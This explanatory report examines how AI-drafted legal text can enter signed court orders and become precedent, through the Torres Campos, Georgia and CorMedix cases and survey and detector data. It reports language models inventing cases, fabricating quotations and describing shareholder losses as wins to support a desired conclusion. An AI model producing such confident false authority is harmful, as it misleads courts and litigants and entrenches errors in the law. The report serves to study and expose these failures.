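# Feedback loops when AI-drafted legal reasoning becomes precedent

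## How a court ruling becomes authority, and where AI drafting enters

A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must follow or may draw on. Courts in the United States, England, India and other countries whose law is based on English common law decide new disputes partly by looking at how earlier courts decided similar ones. A written ruling in these countries therefore settles the dispute between the parties and adds to the law that later judges consult.

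Judges, their staff and the lawyers who prepare drafts for them have begun to write some of these rulings with language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Lawyers and courts can cite these rulings like any others. Developers also train models on court decisions, and legal research tools search those decisions before composing an answer, so one model's output can become training data or source material for another.

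### What binds whom

Suppose a federal trial judge in Oregon rules that a debt collector's letter broke federal consumer law and orders the collector to pay the recipient. The order binds those two parties, who can appeal but cannot take the same dispute to another court. It binds almost nobody else. Another judge in the same courthouse who faces an identical letter next month may read the order and rule the opposite way. So may the judge who wrote it, because a federal trial judge's decision is not binding precedent even for the same judge in a different case, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011).

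The reason is that trial judges don't review one another's work, but an appeals court above them can reverse their decisions. If the collector appeals and the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for Oregon and eight other western states) upholds the order in a published opinion, that opinion becomes binding authority. Every federal trial judge in those nine states must apply its rule, and so must later three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit, until a larger panel of that court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. A judge in Texas, who answers to a different appeals court, may cite the opinion as persuasive authority but need not follow it.

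Federal appeals courts mark most of their decisions "unpublished," which means that they do not bind later panels, but anyone can still find them in a database and cite them. The same is true of many trial court orders. These rulings can have more influence than their formal status suggests. For example, disputes over which documents the parties must give each other before trial rarely reach an appeals court, and lawyers arguing about them cite trial orders because there is little else to cite. In principle, a nonbinding ruling's weight depends on its reasoning, but a hurried reader may just count how many courts have agreed.

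In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, the main source of law is a code written by the legislature, and a single ruling generally does not bind later courts. Article 5 of the French Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. Still, lower courts tend to follow the high courts, which would otherwise overturn them, and judges give considerable weight to a long run of consistent decisions. Some high courts can also bind other courts. A German statute makes the Federal Constitutional Court's decisions binding on them, and a 2004 constitutional amendment let Brazil's Supreme Federal Court issue binding statements of law. One bad ruling probably does less harm in a civil-law system than a bad appellate opinion does in Oregon, but a drafting tool shared by many courts could produce a run of consistent decisions that no judge intended to start.

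### Five steps round the loop

AI-drafted text, meaning text that a language model wrote wholly or partly, whoever signs it, can pass through five steps:

1. **Draft.** A judge, a law clerk (a lawyer, often a recent graduate, who researches and writes for a judge) or an outside lawyer uses a model to write some of a ruling. The outside lawyer's route is the proposed order, a draft ruling that one party's lawyer writes for the judge to sign.
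2. **Signature.** The judge signs, and the text acquires the court's authority.
3. **Publication.** The court releases the ruling and legal databases copy it. Citators, services that list later citations of a case and warn if a court has reversed, overruled or withdrawn it, start to track it.
4. **Citation.** Lawyers rely on the ruling in their arguments, and other judges cite it in theirs.
5. **Return.** A model learns from the ruling as training data, or finds it by retrieval, a method in which a model searches a document collection and writes its answer from what it finds. The answer goes into someone's next draft.

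The judge's signature is legally the most important step. A mistake in an unsigned draft is the drafter's, and the opposing lawyer can easily point it out, but once the judge signs, someone has to persuade a court to correct itself.

Three things can go wrong in this loop. One is lock-in, where an error or choice becomes harder to undo because later decisions rest on it. Suppose the Oregon order misreads a statutory deadline. On the day it is signed, a one-line correction can fix it. Once thirty courts have cited the order and collection firms have built their procedures around the wrong date, a court that corrects the error must disturb those rulings and procedures too. Lawyers recognized this problem long before computers, in the Latin maxim that common error makes law. AI models may change how fast errors arrive and how credible they look.

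Homogenization is a fall in the variety of reasoning, cited cases or wording across courts, and it can happen without any errors. Disagreement has some use in American law because the Supreme Court often waits until appeals courts have split over a question, which lets it compare worked-out answers. There is also a decent argument for uniformity, since like cases ought to come out alike and most litigants gain nothing from a judge's originality. Researchers have started to test whether models reason more alike than judges do. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), a study of federal court filings, leaves to future work the question of whether cases are growing more alike as people draft them with the same tools.

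The remaining concern is that AI-written rulings will become data for later models. A ruling enters training data only when a developer builds a new model, but a search tool can retrieve it as soon as it is in a database. Outside law, researchers have documented model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model-written text. People who build legal datasets already take precautions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests software that looks for false citations, samples only appellate briefs filed before 2022 to lower the risk that a model had written part of them.

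Any of these can happen without the others. Lawyers who copy one another can entrench an error even if no model is used after the first draft, and a ruling that no judge cites can still end up in a training set.

### Three kinds of error

Some kinds of mistakes in an AI draft are easier for a reader to catch than others. A fabricated citation refers to a case that does not exist, or attributes to a real case a quotation it does not contain. A misstated case is real, but the court did not decide what the draft says it did. A draft can also reason badly even when all its citations are accurate.

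The Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* divides citation errors into five types. A database lookup exposes two of them, a case that appears nowhere and a case name that does not match the volume and page cited. Detecting a wrong page reference, an inexact quotation, or a real case cited for something it does not stand for requires access to the opinion itself. The last takes the most work because the checker has to understand the case, not just find a string of words in it.

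None of the five types covers weak reasoning with accurate citations. Suppose an order on a late filing cites three real cases in which courts excused a delay, quotes them word for word, and leaves out a fourth, from the appeals court directly above, that refused to excuse a delay on nearly the same facts. A citation check would find no errors. The only way to find the fault is to redo the legal research, which is the work the draft was meant to save. *Who Checks the Citations?* describes a test set of 1,000 excerpts from real briefs with planted false citations and 300 model-written statements of what a case had decided. The researchers could score software on these because they knew where each error was. A similar answer key for weak arguments seems hard to write, because two competent judges might disagree about them.

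Readers also cannot tell from a weakly reasoned opinion whether AI was used to draft it, because judges wrote such opinions long before 2022. A citation to a nonexistent case, by contrast, prompts questions at once. The public record of AI mistakes in court therefore consists largely of fabricated citations, and it would even if bad reasoning were more common.

### How much AI drafting goes on

The best evidence about judges themselves is a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers listed 1,738 active US federal judges: bankruptcy judges, magistrate judges (who assist the trial courts), district judges (who run them) and appeals judges. They randomly selected about 29% of each group, 502 judges in all, and emailed them a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025. They received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3%.

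Of the judges who replied, 38.4% had never used any of the twelve listed AI tools in their work, and only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database, was the most popular at 38.4%, ahead of ChatGPT at 28.6%. The most common uses were legal research (30.0%) and reviewing documents (15.5%). Of the 110 judges who answered the question about uses, two (1.8%) had used AI to draft documents filed in cases, a category that includes orders and opinions, and three (2.7%) had used it to edit them.

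Taken at face value, that means hardly any federal judges let a model draft their rulings, but the figure is less certain than the random sample makes it look. Sampling error alone makes two in 110 compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 6%. Some answers also conflict. Fifteen judges chose "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting, a few questions earlier, that they used one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Judges who feel awkward about AI may have kept quiet, which would make the figure too low, while enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, which would make it too high.

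The 1.8% figure leaves out AI use by clerks and staff, which judges reported more often than their own for nearly every task (39.8% for legal research). Some judges wrote that they did not know what their staff used, and about a quarter had no official policy on AI use. The survey did not cover state judges, who are most of the judges in the country. Only six of the 51 appeals judges asked replied, so the survey provides the least information about the rulings with the most authority, the published opinions that bind other courts. A judge who signed a lawyer's proposed order without knowing that a model had written it would also have had no AI use to report.

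In written comments, one judge described a clerk who finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Another judge worried about glossing over "some nuance that I would have caught if I did the work myself", a risk the judge already saw with human staff and expected AI to multiply. A third, with between 3,500 and 5,500 cases open at a time, thought chambers were unlikely to spot an invented case in a lawyer's brief unless the opposing lawyer did so first.

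Judges appear to be receiving more AI-written text. Shah and Levy sampled 200 federal civil complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, for each year from 2019 to 2026, and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true share for early 2026 could reasonably be between 13% and 24%. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% on this kind of document. An evaluation they cite found that Pangram missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI-written texts.

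Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to relying on a detector at all. Detectors have tended to flag the writing of non-native English speakers, who may be common among people without lawyers, and in one experiment paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a test in which at least one of seven detectors flagged 89 of 91 essays by non-native speakers. This bias is a much weaker objection to the 18% figure, because it should also have caused false alarms in the 2019–2022 complaints, and there was only one. The objection still has some force because the archive that Shah and Levy sampled holds relatively few filings by people without lawyers. If paraphrasing is common, the true share is above 18%.

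Estimates of how many filings are AI-drafted can depend heavily on the detector's settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* summarizes a Stanford study in which one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California. Legal prose uses a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, which makes AI drafting harder to detect. The researchers therefore calibrated against filings in which courts had already found fictitious citations, where AI use was close to certain, and counted the filings that resembled those more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT. By that measure, hardly any of the Santa Clara complaints from 2022 showed signs of AI drafting, but over a third of those from 2026 did. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports the same share for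 Santa Clara and San Francisco together, excluding debt-collection suits.

*The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of federal complaints by people without lawyers, reached a similar conclusion without a commercial detector. It scored complaints on sentence-length variation, range of vocabulary and the density of words common in AI-generated text, then subtracted the share that had scored high before the public had AI writing tools. The net increase was 13.9% for complaints written from scratch and 4.3% for those on pre-printed forms. These studies cover different courts and different filers, so the 13.9%, 18% and one-third figures do not form a single trend. All of the studies found that the share was close to zero four years ago and is now substantial.

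Text from a complaint enters the loop only if a judge or clerk adopts its wording or citations. The effect on judges' time is more certain. Shah and Levy found that by the second quarter of 2025, docket entries per court from the first 180 days of cases with a self-represented party were 158% above their pre-AI average. Chambers must deal with every entry, which leaves less time for checking drafts.

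Published opinions matter most here, but researchers have measured AI use in them least. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on about 3,000 documents from ten US and Chinese government sources. The average share of text it flagged rose from near zero in 2021 to 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones in 2026. None of the sources was a court. The firmest evidence on opinions seems to be an informal analysis they cite, which included federal court opinions and which the research group Epoch AI posted on X in March 2026.

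Opinions would also be harder to classify than complaints, because several people normally work on a draft in chambers before it is signed. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested detectors on documents that mixed human and AI writing. Binoculars, which judges a text by how predictable its words are, flagged as AI-written fewer than half of the documents that were more than three-quarters AI-written. Pangram's models flagged a quarter or more of those that were less than a quarter AI-written. If a clerk drafted an opinion with a model and a judge then rewrote half of it, one detector could label it human and the other could label it AI.

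## The Torres Campos case: a fabricated citation reaches a signed order

In a California dispute over a dog, a judicial officer signed an order containing two fabricated citations, one of which originated in a Reddit article. The lawyers' filings show how the citations got there, whereas an AI detector could only estimate how much of the order a model wrote. The California Court of Appeal traced the citations in its March 5, 2026 opinion, *In re Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (case number D085584). The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, a packet of materials for a panel discussion, reprints the opinion.

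### From Reddit to the signature

Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership in July 2022. The judgment divided their property and did not mention pets. Two years later Torres asked the San Diego family court for shared custody of a dog named Kyra, under a California statute that lets judges decide who cares for a separating couple's pet. Munoz opposed the request, and her cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free.

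Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer that Munoz would rely on two precedents. One was *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 decision of the California Supreme Court that made the parties' emotional well-being crucial in custody disputes. The other was *Marriage of Teegarden*, supposedly from 1995, on the importance of stability. *Twigg* does not exist, and the volume and page Bonar gave for it belong to a criminal case. The real *Teegarden* dates from 1986, has a different citation, and concerns spousal support for a husband with lupus.

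*Twigg* came from the Reddit article, whose author, a blogger and animal rescuer using the name Sassafras Patterdale, called it a "watershed" decision. A paralegal friend sent the article to Munoz. Bonar later said she heard it read out at a family dinner and believed it. Munoz then cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the court and said it applied to pets. Torres disputed Munoz's statements in a reply but did not point out that the case was fictitious.

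A court commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge with both sides' agreement, heard the matter on September 19, 2024. No court reporter recorded the hearing. The commissioner made no visitation order and told the lawyer for Torres, the losing party, to write up the ruling. In the lawyer's draft, the court cited *Twigg* and *Teegarden* as the reason it must consider the parties' well-being and stability. The draft also gave a separate ground, that Torres had not visited Kyra in the past year and so had no substantial relationship with the dog.

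The commissioner approved the draft as conforming to the oral ruling. That check tests whether the lawyer wrote down the right decision, so an invented case can easily pass it, especially if someone mentioned the case at the hearing. Bonar could not recall whether anyone had. In describing Munoz's declaration, the appeals court mentions only *Twigg*, so *Teegarden* probably reached the draft through either the hearing or Bonar's letter.

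The arrangement also removed the usual check on a proposed order. Normally the winner's lawyer drafts the order, and the loser has a strong reason to challenge it. Here the loser's lawyer drafted it using the winner's authorities, which the winner had no reason to question.

### The order as proof that the case exists

Torres appealed but filed no opening brief, and the appeals court dismissed the case in August 2025. When Torres asked the court to reinstate it, Bonar cited both cases again to argue that the appeal raised nothing new. The court denied the request. In a second motion, Torres finally objected that the two cases were "invented case law."

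Bonar replied that both were "valid, published precedents" and that Torres's lawyer did not know how to search for them. She gave a decision date for *Twigg* and citations to two other series of law reports. These details were also false and did not match her original citation. For *Teegarden*, she admitted a typographical error and described the real spousal-support ruling as though it helped her. She also argued that Torres's failure to find *Twigg* did not undermine the trial court's reliance on it in the signed order.

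The appeals court reinstated the appeal and told her to produce a copy of *Twigg* from an official reporter. She admitted only then that the case did not exist. She said she had assumed citations in the Superior Court's official record "had already been vetted." That is a poor excuse from the lawyer whose own letter had relied on both cases, but another lawyer reading the Superior Court's order for the first time might well have assumed the same thing.

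In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at a different district of the same appeals court, uses the title phrase for the way an invented case looks more legitimate once genuine legal documents repeat it. Techdirt's *A Reddit Post, An AI Hallucination, And Two Lawyers* argues that at every step someone assumed that someone earlier had checked the cases. Bonar's statement supports this account of her own later filings. Neither Torres's lawyer nor the commissioner has said on the record why they did not look the cases up, and haste would explain it just as well as misplaced trust.

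It is less clear how much of this a language model did. At oral argument, Bonar acknowledged that she had no paid legal research subscription, had been using online resources including AI, and may have got false information about both cases that way. This is the only admission of AI use in the case. The court described *Teegarden* as "apparently generated by AI." A model probably also produced the extra details for *Twigg*, since Bonar never offered another source for them.

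Nobody has established where Patterdale got *Twigg*. Techdirt treats it as an AI model's invention, but the court made no such finding, and a person could have made it up. Copying accounts for both the declaration and the proposed order, so nothing suggests that Munoz or Torres's lawyer used AI for either. The false citations therefore seem to have passed from the opposing side's papers into a judicial order without the use of AI.

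### An error that survived its appeal

The appeals court agreed with Torres that the order was defective. Judges have discretion over pet custody, and a higher court intervenes only if they abuse it, for example by basing a decision on a mistaken view of the law. The panel held that relying "in material part" on fictional cases is an abuse of discretion. It acknowledged that well-being and stability might be proper factors and that the commissioner might have reached the same result from genuine law, but said the invented holdings could have affected how much weight those factors received.

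The court still affirmed the order because Torres had forfeited the point. Forfeiture means that a party ordinarily cannot raise a matter on appeal if it could have objected in the trial court and did not. Torres's lawyer had written the fabricated citations into the draft and submitted it without objecting to them. The judges could have overlooked the forfeiture, but they declined because that would have excused the lawyer's failure to verify what she asked a court to sign.

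Torres also wanted the court to adopt a multi-factor test for deciding who gets a pet. The argument failed because he supplied no transcript or agreed summary of the hearing, so the judges could not tell what the commissioner had considered. The order stands, with *Twigg* and *Teegarden* still in it. Bonar had to pay $5,000, more than the $1,500 and $1,750 in two recent cases from the same appellate district. The amount was higher because she had persisted after the warning and still had not fully explained the extra details.

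Without the forfeiture rule, a losing lawyer whom a judge asked to draft the order could plant a flaw, keep quiet, and use the flaw to win a reversal. The rule also encourages lawyers to raise mistakes while they are easy to fix. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras*, a mother's lawyer did what lawyers are supposed to do and promptly told the trial court that the father's closing brief contained fictitious case law. But the rule punishes a lawyer's carelessness by leaving the court's error in place.

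Appeals catch mistakes like this one only if a party appeals on time, someone looks up the case, and the party who complains still has the right to do so. Torres's appeal was nearly over before anyone raised the problem. The appeals court had already denied his first motion, which Bonar had opposed by citing the two nonexistent cases, though nothing suggests that the judges relied on them.

The appeals court published its opinion, which makes it binding on California's trial courts, and anyone who finds it will learn that both cases are fictitious. But Torres is still subject to an order that the appeals court called an abuse of discretion.

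### Three orders that Georgia courts set aside

Georgia's appellate courts reviewed three similar orders in just under a year and let none of them stand. In each case, the lawyer for the side that won in the trial court had apparently prepared the order, so the appealing party was not attacking its own lawyer's work.

*Shahid v. Esaam*, decided by the Georgia Court of Appeals in 2025, grew out of a divorce. Sufyan Esaam had notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, meaning a public notice instead of papers delivered to her. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, later asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have drafted the order. She had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, along with five others that also do not seem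 to exist.

On appeal, Shahid pointed out the fictitious cases. Lynch's brief did not address this and cited more fictitious cases. Eleven of its 15 citations were bogus, seven to invented cases and four to real cases unrelated to the argument. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay her opponent's legal fees. The court vacated the order, directed the trial court to hold a new hearing, and imposed a $2,500 penalty on Lynch, the most its rules allow.

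Shahid, like Torres, had no transcript. Georgia's appellate judges normally presume in that situation that the trial court followed the law, but they held that two nonexistent cases cited on the face of the order rebutted the presumption. They did not discuss whether she had objected before the judge signed. She might have lost in California, where the *Torres Campos* court treated failing to object to a draft order as a separate ground for forfeiture from having written it.

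The Georgia judges made no finding about who put the false cases into the order and could only speculate that AI had written Lynch's brief. They remarked that the brief's 73% rate of bogus citations was consistent with a general-purpose model, because Stanford researchers had found older models wrong at least 75% of the time about a court's core ruling. The invented cases are much better evidence of AI use than this comparison, which is weak because the 73% counts bad citations in a brief and the 75% counts wrong answers to test questions.

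The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, reports that its author had never seen a court note that a judge's order contained a citation likely made up by AI. Less than a year later, a court noted the same problem in a murder case.

The Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026) concerned a woman serving life plus 13 years. The trial court had denied her a new trial in an order largely prepared by the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie. Nine of the order's citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that the justices raised the errors at oral argument. Leslie answered that she did not believe the citations had been in the version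 she submitted.

After the court demanded a written explanation, she acknowledged in an affidavit that she had used AI software to draft both her trial court briefs and the proposed order, and that nobody had independently checked the citations. She identified twelve more bad citations in the trial court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief. Her sworn admission is direct evidence that AI was used to draft the *Payne* order, whereas its use in the California and *Shahid* orders is inferred.

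On May 5, 2026, the court vacated the order and told the trial court to issue a new one, which neither side's lawyers were allowed to prepare. It suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months and required her to complete twelve extra hours of legal education before returning. It also admonished the district attorney's office, but two justices dissented from that decision because the district attorney had apologized and already taken action. According to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026), that action included a suspension and a grievance to the State Bar. Payne's conviction stood, but almost eight months after the defective order she was again waiting for a trial judge to rule on her request.

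In *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, three Black former principals sued a school district for race discrimination, and their lawyer drafted the trial court's order. On June 10, 2026, the Georgia Court of Appeals found at least one hallucinated case in the order, according to the passage reproduced in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026). The order also misquoted real cases, applied federal law on motions to dismiss, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination, and ignored binding Georgia precedent. *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026) reports that the appeals court overturned the order and held the district immune from some of the claims.

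The absence of the Georgia precedent probably did more damage than the hallucinated case, and no citation check would have exposed that omission. The *Henry County* judges called it "regrettable" that the trial court had caught none of the errors.

### Judges signed lawyers' drafts long before AI

Some lawyers and judges will reply that none of this is really about AI. For generations, overloaded trial judges have asked lawyers to write their orders, and the Volokh Conspiracy post calls the practice common in many state courts. An opinion on the Maine Judicial Branch website describes one case where nobody suggests that AI was involved. The judge announced from the bench that a mother's parental rights should end, then promised to sign an order once the government department opposing her had prepared it.

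In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court warned that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate when they draft a judge's findings, but it held that findings a judge adopts word for word are still the judge's own. In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), it considered a Georgia death-penalty case in which the trial judge had signed an order written by the state's lawyers without changing it, and the order recounted evidence from a witness who did not exist.

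The reply is right that judges signed drafts without checking them before 2022, and they would have signed some bad ones in 2026 even without language models. The *Torres Campos* court in effect accepted this when it amended its opinion on March 13, 2026, to stress that judges who never use AI must still verify the citations in lawyers' drafts.

But AI changes what is in the drafts. A lawyer can now invent cases by accident, many times over, whereas twenty years ago it had to be deliberate and being caught once could end a career. Lynch's trial court filing cited seven cases, and apparently none was real. Leslie had to disown citations in the order, in her trial briefs and in her appeal brief.

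The invented cases are also more convincing than most people could make up. In one of Lynch's, *Miller v. Miller*, a court had supposedly approved notice by publication after a husband failed to find a wife who had left the marital home without a forwarding address, which is almost exactly what Esaam was arguing. The brief gave two citations for the case, and one leads to a real Georgia decision involving a party named Miller, though that was a criminal appeal. A clerk checking quickly could see the name and move on. A citation with a volume, a page and a closely matching holding is no longer decent evidence that somebody has read the case.

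The effect on the work of checking is more mixed. A careful reader needs about as long as before to look up an invented case, or to read a real but irrelevant one, such as the four in Lynch's appeal brief. But a model can fill a draft with authorities with almost no effort from the writer, so checking now takes more work relative to writing.

That weakens the main reason for asking lawyers to draft orders, which is to save the judge's time. In *Payne*, the Georgia Supreme Court took the drafting away from the lawyers, but only for that case. Some trial courts there have instead put the burden on lawyers. The Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026), issued by a judge in Atlanta, covers proposed orders as well as briefs. A certificate identifies who is to blame if a cited case turns out to be false, but the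 judge still has to look up the case before signing to know whether it is.

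## The CorMedix opinion: cited elsewhere before it was withdrawn

Federal judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on June 30, 2025, in a suit against the drug company CorMedix, and withdrew it on July 23. While the faulty orders in California and Georgia caused trouble inside the cases where judges signed them, shareholders suing a different drug company cited Neals's opinion to another judge before he withdrew it.

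CorMedix developed DefenCath, an antimicrobial solution that sits in a patient's catheter between uses to prevent infection. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to approve it in 2021 and again in 2022, partly because of problems at the Spanish factory CorMedix had chosen, and the share price fell by more than half after each announcement. Shareholders sued for fraud, alleging that executives kept reassuring investors despite a warning in an internal audit that the factory would never pass an FDA inspection.

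CorMedix asked Neals to dismiss the suit. At that stage a judge assumes the shareholders' factual claims are true and asks whether they would add up to fraud. Scienter, the legal term for an intent to deceive, is often the difficult part because a 1995 federal statute requires shareholders to allege facts that strongly suggest it. Neals ruled that the shareholders had done so and let the suit continue.

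### Three defeats reported as victories

On July 22 Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, wrote to Neals about errors in the opinion. The fullest account of the letter is in the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals had described three earlier securities rulings as wins for shareholders, and all three were losses:

- In *Dang v. Amarin* (2024), the court had supposedly applied the "core operations doctrine," which lets a judge assume that executives knew about problems with their main product. It had actually rejected that argument and dismissed the suit.
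- In *Intelligroup* (2007), it had supposedly held executives to account for certifying company reports while they knew of serious control failures. It had actually declined to infer knowledge from the certifications.
- In *Stichting Pensioenfonds Metaal en Techniek v. Verizon*, access to internal emails and memos had supposedly supported a finding of scienter. Neals placed this case in New York in 2021. The likely match is a 2025 New Jersey ruling that does not discuss internal emails or memos.

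Lichtman also listed five quotations that did not appear in the cases Neals cited for them, and two that Neals attributed to CorMedix or its chief executive although the shareholders had never alleged them. One of those two was that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing."

All of these errors favored the shareholders. That may be because the defense lawyer who listed them had little reason to include any that favored CorMedix. One would also expect this pattern if somebody had asked a language model for authority to support a conclusion already reached.

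Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* notes that none of the cited cases seems to be invented and that the opinion's legal conclusions may not be wrong. One false quotation, that the absence of insider trading "is not dispositive," is close to the US Supreme Court's holding in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that shareholders can show scienter without alleging a motive. Looking up *Dang* or *Intelligroup* in a database would have raised no doubts, though the wrong court and year given for the Verizon case might have looked odd.

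### The citation in the Outlook case

Outlook Therapeutics was fighting a similar suit in the same federal district. Its shareholders alleged that it had hidden weak evidence and poor manufacturing controls for an eye drug it wanted the FDA to approve. Outlook, too, had asked its judge to dismiss the case. After Neals ruled, the shareholders filed a notice of supplemental authority, a short filing that alerts a judge to a relevant decision, usually one issued after the briefs. The CorMedix opinion did not bind the Outlook judge, but it was persuasive authority from a very similar case.

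If the judge's clerk had checked that notice in the ordinary way, the clerk would have found a real opinion in which Judge Neals had let a similar suit against a drug company continue. The notice could have been entirely accurate. The errors were in Neals's descriptions of other cases, and a reader had to look up those cases to find them. Few people have time to do that for a trial court ruling.

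Outlook's lawyers, from the firm Cooley, warned their judge that the CorMedix opinion "contains pervasive and material inaccuracies," according to Bloomberg Law reporting quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations*. They were better placed than most to notice the errors because they were defending a drug company against its shareholders in New Jersey, and so probably already knew *Dang*, a recent win for another drug company in the same court.

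The shareholders' lawyers then told Bloomberg Law that they would withdraw the notice. The court dismissed their complaint on December 23, 2025, according to Outlook Therapeutics' quarterly report for June 2026. Part of the dismissal was final, but the court let the shareholders rewrite the rest of the complaint, which they did in February and April 2026.

Techdirt called the episode a "nightmare scenario," and Above the Law wrote that the hallucinations were burrowing into the record. Both describe the risk fairly, but a lawyer citing an opinion is less serious than a court relying on it. The opposing lawyers, who were from a large firm defending a potentially expensive case, caught this citation within weeks. A person without a lawyer, facing the same notice, would probably have let it pass.

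The citation may have hastened the withdrawal, since an equally faulty opinion that nobody had cited would have attracted less scrutiny. Cooley's warning came earlier in July than Lichtman's letter, which mentioned that the Outlook parties were already arguing about the errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) reproduces that passage and Lichtman's statement that CorMedix was not asking Neals to reconsider the result.

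At least one other firm used the opinion before Neals withdrew it. In a July 7 press release, Grabar Law Office (2025) cited the June 30 ruling to recruit CorMedix shareholders for further legal action. The release relied only on the outcome and main findings, which did not change when Neals ruled again, so it seems to have misled nobody about where the case stood.

### An intern, an early draft and a senator

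Lichtman's complaint to the judge did not mention AI. The ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* reported that an unnamed person had told Reuters a temporary assistant used AI for research. Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* warned that lawyers might never find out what had happened, because they could not compel the judge to explain.

On October 6, 2025, Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Neals eight questions about AI use, review procedures and the removal of the opinion, and received an answer. He also wrote to Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi who had replaced an error-filled order that July.

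In a letter dated October 20, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure, breaking the rules of both his chambers and the intern's school. Opinions in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but someone had filed this early draft by mistake before any review. He has since put his previously verbal AI ban in writing and strengthened the review process.

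This account is plausible but leaves gaps. Neals did not say how an unreviewed draft came to be filed as a court opinion. Legal research also doesn't readily explain the false quotations from CorMedix, which concern the facts alleged in the complaint, so either AI wrote more of the draft than he acknowledged or someone made those mistakes without it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* states that both judges admitted their staff had used AI to draft the orders, but Neals admitted only that it was used for research.

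In his letter to the courts' administrators, he also said that the quick withdrawal had avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel." He did not mention the Outlook case, where lawyers had to spend time, and presumably their client's money, correcting his opinion.

Some judges thought Neals had drawn the wrong lesson. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in San Diego, told Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that courts should "run towards technology, not away from it." She added that students now arrive in chambers having learned to write with AI and may assume that it is allowed. Neals's experience supports at least her second point. His chambers already had a ban when the intern broke it, so a written ban helps only if people read and follow it. The review is a stronger protection because it is meant to catch errors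 regardless of who made them.

### What withdrawal can and cannot undo

A withdrawn opinion has no legal force. On July 23, Neals wrote that the opinion and its accompanying order "were entered in error" and ordered the clerk of court to remove both from the docket, the public list of filings in a case. A note in their place now refers readers to a later order.

Copies of the opinion survive. Lichtman had attached the whole opinion to his letter as an exhibit, and the clerk's office keeps a copy under its record-retention rules. Legal databases and individual lawyers had more than three weeks to save their own. A citator's warning protects a lawyer who looks the opinion up before citing it, but not someone reading a saved copy. The warning also doesn't change a brief that has already quoted the opinion, and nobody notifies the people who relied on it.

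The withdrawal order also doesn't identify the errors. A lawyer who reads it learns not to cite the June opinion, but could still believe that the *Dang* court had applied the core operations doctrine. The appeals court's published opinion in *Torres Campos* is more useful to later readers because it names the two fictitious cases.

In the replacement opinion of August 19, Neals (2025) again refused to dismiss the suit. He still cited *Intelligroup*, but now for a rule that helps companies, that silence is not fraud unless there is a duty to speak. In a footnote on page 10, he wrote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion," but he did not mention the false quotations or reversed outcomes. Grassley's complaint that the replacement made no mention of the withdrawn opinion is therefore mostly right.

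The identical result is hard to interpret. Genuine authorities may have supported the conclusion despite the errors, and the 60 pages of new reasoning are some evidence for that. It is also possible that a judge who has publicly decided a question is less likely to decide it differently two months later.

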